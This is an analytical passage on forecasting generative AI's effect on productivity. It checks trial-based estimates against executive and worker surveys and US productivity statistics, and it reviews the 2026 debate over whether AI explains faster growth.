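A forecast can discount for the same cause twice. To check for this, the forecaster can ask what change to the trial would have made each factor unnecessary. Drawing firms at random would remove the need for one factor, and counting accepted reports would remove the need for another. Two factors overlap if a single change would remove the need for both. Here, part of the 0.7 factor for introduction might reflect managers who never reassign saved time, which the output factor already covers. Raising the 0.7 to 0.85 to remove the overlap would lift the TFP gain from 0.42 to 0.51 percent. Citing the same study for two discounts is another warning sign.

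A forecast can mistakenly discount the same input twice. Korinek and colleagues start their modest scenario with a gain of 0.30 log points, which they describe as all-in and which is already about a fifth of the estimate from conversations with Claude. Someone who mistakes this for a raw trial result and multiplies it by 0.196 will end up with less than 4 percent of the conversation-based estimate. Their adoption share also already allows for light use by firms, so halving it for that reason would repeat the mistake. Such errors are hard to see in the final number, so readers have to check where each input came from.

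Leaving out the adoption share in the example would apply the trial's gain to people who do not use the tool, raising the TFP gain from 0.42 to 1.06 percent. Any forecast that multiplies a gain per user by the whole exposed workforce contains this error, even if it never mentions adoption. But multiplying by the adoption share would understate the gain if the trial's average already includes people who had the tool and did not use it.

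**Treating a level as a growth rate.** The 0.42 percent is the total gain by 2030, which adds about 0.12 percentage points a year to growth over three and a half years. A forecaster who instead adds 0.42 points every year will predict a gain of about 1.5 percent by 2030. Extending the rate past the end date is also wrong, and the MIT Stone Center warns that its yearly figures apply only to the period of each forecast. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035 but only 3.7 percent by 2075, with a permanent effect on growth of less than 0.04 points a year. Repeating the first decade's gain until 2075 would give 7.7 percent.

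A ratio borrowed from a different kind of programme can mislead. Part of the tutoring ratio reflects a shortage of tutors, which has no equivalent in software. Standard rules from other fields can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. The Greater Manchester guidance cuts expected benefits by more as the evidence gets older, up to 40 percent when it is over five years old. That makes sense for a job-training scheme, but an old AI trial usually tested a weaker model than people have now, so its age is a reason to raise the estimate.

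## Checking the forecast against surveys and national statistics

People already do some of the economy's work with AI, so a forecast for 2030 also implies a gain today. Korinek and colleagues estimate that people did 1.4 percent of all work with AI in mid-2026. If AI saves 30 percent on that work, as it did in the invented trial, the aggregation formula gives a gain so far of 0.25 percent before any discount. The four adjustment factors from the worked forecast reduce it to 0.05 percent. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT came out, the difference between the two figures is about 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. If national statistics can't detect a difference that small, they can't yet show which discount is right.

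### How large a gain must be before it shows

Productivity figures vary far more than that. The BLS first estimated that US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, as Newsroom America reported in August. By November, the figure for that quarter was 2.1 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). The third-quarter rate was 3.6 percent.

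A yearly rate is the growth that would result if one quarter's pace lasted all year, so revising one quarter's rate by 0.7 points changes the year's growth by nearly 0.2 points. The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects that AI's contribution to growth will peak at 0.2 points in 2032, so an ordinary revision can be about as large as the effect a forecaster is looking for.

A simple formula gives the rise in average growth that a test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting:

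detectable rise = 2.8 × SD of yearly growth ÷ √(years of data)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 standard errors for statistical significance and 0.84 for the 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Suppose yearly growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point.

| Years of data | Detectable rise in yearly growth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points |
| 3 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points |
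| 30 | 0.5 points |

Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which adds 2.1 points a year, would be detectable within two years. Their substantial scenario would take about 30 years to detect this way, and a steady gain of 0.2 points a year would take nearly 200 years. These estimates are optimistic because the formula assumes that economists know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Surveys of firms and workers can detect smaller effects because researchers can ask about AI directly.

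### Executives at nearly 6,000 firms

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such survey of managers, reported in *Firm Data on AI*. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions. Central banks helped recruit the executives.

On average, 69 percent of firms across the four countries used AI. ITPro reports a range of 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States. The US Census Bureau's figure at about the same time was 18 percent. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten, which they attribute partly to differences in samples and questions. Their own survey counts chatbots as well as uses such as making images and processing data with machine learning.

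When asked about the past three years, 89 percent of executives in the survey reported no effect on productivity (defined as sales per employee), and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. These answers are strong evidence against large and widespread gains. If the other 11 percent had all gained 5 percent, the average firm would have gained only 0.55 percent. But the answers can't rule out a small gain. At a firm with sales of $10 million, a gain of 0.25 percent is worth $25,000, which hardly any executive could distinguish from ordinary business fluctuations.

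The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, or about 0.5 points a year. American executives expect 2.25 percent. Across the four countries, the 1.4 percent comes from a 0.8 percent rise in output and a 0.7 percent fall in employment (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). About half of the expected gain comes from employing fewer people, and the people these firms no longer need may not find equally productive work elsewhere. Some of the extra output may also be business taken from rivals. If the executives are right about their firms, their forecast is therefore an upper estimate for the economy.

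### Finance chiefs' reported and implied gains

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, measured the gain in two ways. Near the end of 2025 they surveyed 734 executives, most of them chief financial officers, mainly through a regular survey that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much it had changed revenue and employment, which gives a second estimate:

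implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

| | Reported gain in output per worker | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

The implied gain for 2025 is a third of the reported one. Baslandze and colleagues think most of the difference will appear later, because staff finish tasks faster but spend some of their time learning and experimenting, and better products take a while to bring in revenue. They point out that the reported gains for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026 in all four sectors they examined, which is consistent with a delay of about a year.

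This is weaker support than it looks, because the 2026 figures are expectations. The finance chiefs may overestimate AI's effect on work, as METR's programmers did, or the saved time may never lead to more sales. The answers are also imprecise because respondents chose from ranges. The researchers counted "1 to 5 percent" as 3 percent and "little to no change" as zero, so someone who believed the gain was 0.5 percent had no accurate option. The results held up when the researchers tried other ways of converting the ranges.

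National statistics offer a rough test of the expected 1.8 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If AI had raised productivity by 1.8 percent throughout the economy, everything else would have added only 0.3 percent. Syverson notes that productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, with hardly any help from generative AI. It seems more likely that the finance chiefs were too optimistic, or that some of the gains came at other firms' expense, than that other sources of growth slowed so much. The survey gives some reason to suspect that firms gained at others' expense, since implied gains were larger at firms that used AI to improve products and reach customers, and had no clear association with cutting labour costs.

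Forecasters can check the pass-through factor against the ratio between implied and reported gains, which is 0.33. This is near the bottom of the 0.3 to 0.8 range in the worked forecast. If delay explains why the ratio is low, it should rise in later surveys.

### From hours saved to national productivity

Workers' own estimates of their time savings lead to a much larger figure. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) takes these estimates from a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week report how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The paper counts everyone else as saving no time.

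By this measure, AI saved 1.4 percent of all working hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, 39.2 percent of workers had used AI for work in the past week, and they used it during 6.3 percent of all working hours, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. For every 100 hours worked, then, workers used AI for 6.3 hours and saved 2.2, so the same work would have taken 8.5 hours without it. The reported saving on AI-assisted work is therefore 26 percent (2.2 ÷ 8.5), about as large as in many trials.

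The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* describes how Bick and colleagues then put the hours, wages and time savings into a standard model of how an economy turns labour and capital into output. In such a model, saving 1 percent of hours raises output by less than 1 percent, because workers get no extra capital to go with the extra time. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* reports that, for late 2024, the model gave a potential productivity gain of 1.1 percent since 2022. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* covers a later update, in which saving 1.6 percent of hours gave a gain of 1.3 percent.

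In both cases the gain is about 0.8 times the share of hours saved. If that ratio still holds, the latest saving, 2.17 percent before rounding, implies a gain of

2.17 × 0.8 = 1.7 percent

This is seven times the 0.25 percent at the start of the section. The saving per task is similar in both calculations, so the gap comes mainly from the share of work counted as done with AI, which is 6.3 percent of hours in one and 1.4 percent of work in the other. Someone who asks a chatbot two questions in an hour may count the whole hour as assisted. Korinek and colleagues' measure, which gives assisted tasks half weight, is stricter. The true figure could be anywhere between the two.

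The 1.7 percent estimate also depends on people estimating their time savings correctly and using all the saved time for work. If they spend half of it on leisure at work, the gain falls to about 0.9 percent. If they also report twice the time they save, it falls to about 0.4 percent.

Forecasters also should not expect time savings to grow as fast as AI use. In an earlier comparison by the St. Louis Fed, an extra 10 percentage points of working time spent with AI was associated with only 1.7 points more time saved. The latest figures imply an average saving of about 3.4 hours for every 10 hours of AI-assisted work, twice that rate. People probably start with the tasks where AI helps most.

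### The dispute over US productivity

American productivity has in fact grown faster since 2023, and economists disagree about how much of the increase is due to AI. The San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026) gives these averages for output per hour in the business sector:

| Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1996 to 2004 | 3.3% |
| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5% |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% |

An extra point of growth for three and a quarter years comes to about 3.25 percent more output per hour.

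Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer-support study, argued in February 2026 that AI's effect had become visible. According to Imas's summary of his argument, a revision to official figures had cut payroll growth by about 403,000 jobs, while GDP was still growing at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Producing the same output with fewer workers means higher productivity, and Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. The revision explains only a small part of that growth, since 403,000 jobs are about a quarter of one percent of all American jobs.

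Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, had been sceptical but changed his mind in March. He found that productivity grew by an average of 2.2 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the end of 2025, two high points in the business cycle. Since 1973, it had grown faster only in the dotcom era. Productivity was also 2.2 percent higher than the Congressional Budget Office had forecast just before the pandemic.

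Furman's starting date is better than 2022 or 2023. Productivity appeared to jump and then fall back during the pandemic, which Syverson attributes mostly to measurement, so growth measured from the low point looks too fast. But the earlier date also makes AI a less likely cause, because half of Furman's six years had passed before ChatGPT existed. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues also find that most of the pickup came before the current AI tools and probably has other causes, though they expect large and lasting effects from AI later. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it can't reflect the latest figures.

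Those other causes could include more investment and heavier use of existing staff and equipment. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (Thomas, 2026) reports San Francisco Fed research showing that these contributed 1.3 points a year to growth after early 2023, nearly double their earlier contribution. The increase would explain about 0.6 of the extra 1 point. Another possible cause is a change in who is working, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is low. If nine people each produce $100 an hour and a tenth produces $50, the average is $95. When the tenth leaves, the average rises to $100, although nobody has become more productive.

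Total factor productivity (TFP) should help separate these explanations, because it leaves out the effect of extra capital. In May 2026 the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* found that TFP did not yet show the broad gains visible in labour productivity. This counts against a large AI effect so far. Part of the extra investment is spending on AI itself, so AI may well have raised labour productivity through new data centres. A trial that times office workers does not measure that effect.

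Comparing industries can also help separate AI's effect from that of a recession or a change in immigration policy, which affects many industries at once. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI. But a small group of industries produced most of the national gain, and AI adoption explained little of the change in how much each industry contributed.

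The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, is the most striking case. Its output per worker rose by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026). The sector has only 1.8 percent of the country's workers, but each produces far more than the average worker. If it accounts for about 6 percent of GDP, the extra 6 percentage points add nearly 0.4 points to national growth. But data centres need few staff and sell computing to AI companies, so some of this growth comes from supplying AI rather than using it.

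The newest national figures support neither side. US productivity rose 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, well above what analysts expected, but growth over the whole year was 2.1 percent. That is less than the 2.7 percent Brynjolfsson estimated for 2025, even though more people were using AI. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes that the official release gave no further detail on the causes. Two weeks later, according to Schneider's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (2026), Federal Reserve vice chair Philip Jefferson still placed any productivity gains from AI "in the future".

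The two sides are closer on the size of the effect so far than the headlines suggest. Furman said in July that AI might have added about 0.5 points in total since 2019 and was not necessarily the main cause of the faster growth (Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*), an effect Carollo and colleagues could call small. In the same article, Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD is more skeptical, calculating that TFP explained none of the growth in 2024 and 2025 and fell in 2026.

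| Estimate of AI's effect so far | Total gain | Share of the extra 3.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation formula, no discount | 0.25% | 8% |
| Furman's judgement | 0.5% | 15% |
| Workers' reports, half the time lost to leisure | 0.9% | 28% |
| Workers' reports at face value | 1.7% | 52% |

The first row is a gain in TFP and the others are gains in labour productivity, but that difference is small compared with the spread among the estimates. A range of roughly 0.2 to 0.9 percent seems most reasonable, which would mean that other causes explain most of the pickup. Anyone who cites growth of 2.5 percent a year as proof that the trials were right credits AI with far more than even the workers who use it report.

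### What five groups of forecasters expect

A forecaster can also compare an estimate with other people's. Karger and colleagues surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with very accurate records, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 2.0 percent that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term.

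An extra half a percentage point of growth a year from mid-2026 to the start of 2030 would make GDP about 1.75 percent higher. This is close to Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, where GDP is 1.6 percent higher and TFP 0.7 percent higher. The worked forecast gave a TFP gain of 0.42 percent with the tools in the trial and 0.85 percent with better ones, so it fits the forecasters' expectations fairly well. The comparison is loose, because respondents may have had reasons other than AI for expecting faster growth. The agreement between the five groups is also weaker evidence than five independent findings would be, because respondents follow the same news and many know the same official forecasts.

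The groups' central forecasts do not rule out much larger effects. When Karger and colleagues asked about a future in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, experts expected economic growth of around 4 percent a year. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall to AI. Output per worker would then grow even faster than output, and national statistics would show this within a couple of years. Someone who thinks this future is likely should expect a large gain regardless of what an office trial found in 2026.

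### Evidence for a lighter or heavier discount

Weak national productivity data are consistent with either a small effect from AI or a late one. Suppose one forecaster expects AI to add 0.1 points to growth every year, and another expects nothing until 2029 and 0.5 points a year after that. If productivity would otherwise grow by 1.5 percent a year, they predict growth of 1.6 and 1.5 percent, respectively, for the next two or three years. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1 point, a three-year average has a standard error of 0.58 points, so almost any result fits both predictions. Even if growth averages 2.0 percent, someone who started out thinking the two forecasts equally likely should raise the probability of the small, steady effect to only 53 percent.

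There are good explanations for a delayed effect, including the cost of reorganisation behind the productivity J-curve, and for a small one. The Danish study found no change in pay or hours even among daily users, which is consistent with both. Other data can distinguish a delayed effect from a small one sooner, if the forecaster decides beforehand what each discount implies.

For example, if revenue was merely lagging behind faster work, the gain implied by the finance chiefs' answers about 2026 should be near the expected 1.8 percent. That would count against a heavy discount, particularly if the firms' rivals had not lost sales. If the implied gain is 0.6 percent again, and reported gains are still three times as large, that would count against a light discount.

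The case for heavily discounting pilot gains would also weaken if the share of executives who see an effect on productivity rose from about one in ten to a third, or if total factor productivity began to grow faster in industries that buy AI but don't sell it. A light discount would be hard to defend if the hours people work with AI doubled and the heaviest users still grew no faster than before.

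Industries that use AI heavily provide the best test, because the predictions are further apart there. Suppose workers in an industry use AI for 40 percent of their work, again with a saving of 30 percent and a labour share of 0.6. Before any discount, productivity should rise by 7.2 percent. A discount factor of 0.7 reduces that gain to 5.0 percent, and a factor of 0.2 reduces it to 1.4 percent. This gap of 3.6 points is large enough to show up when several such industries are compared with similar ones that use little AI. In information services, the heaviest user in the St. Louis Fed comparison, workers spent 14.0 percent of their hours with AI. At that level, the two factors predict gains of 1.8 and 0.5 percent, and an unusually good or bad year could easily hide the difference.
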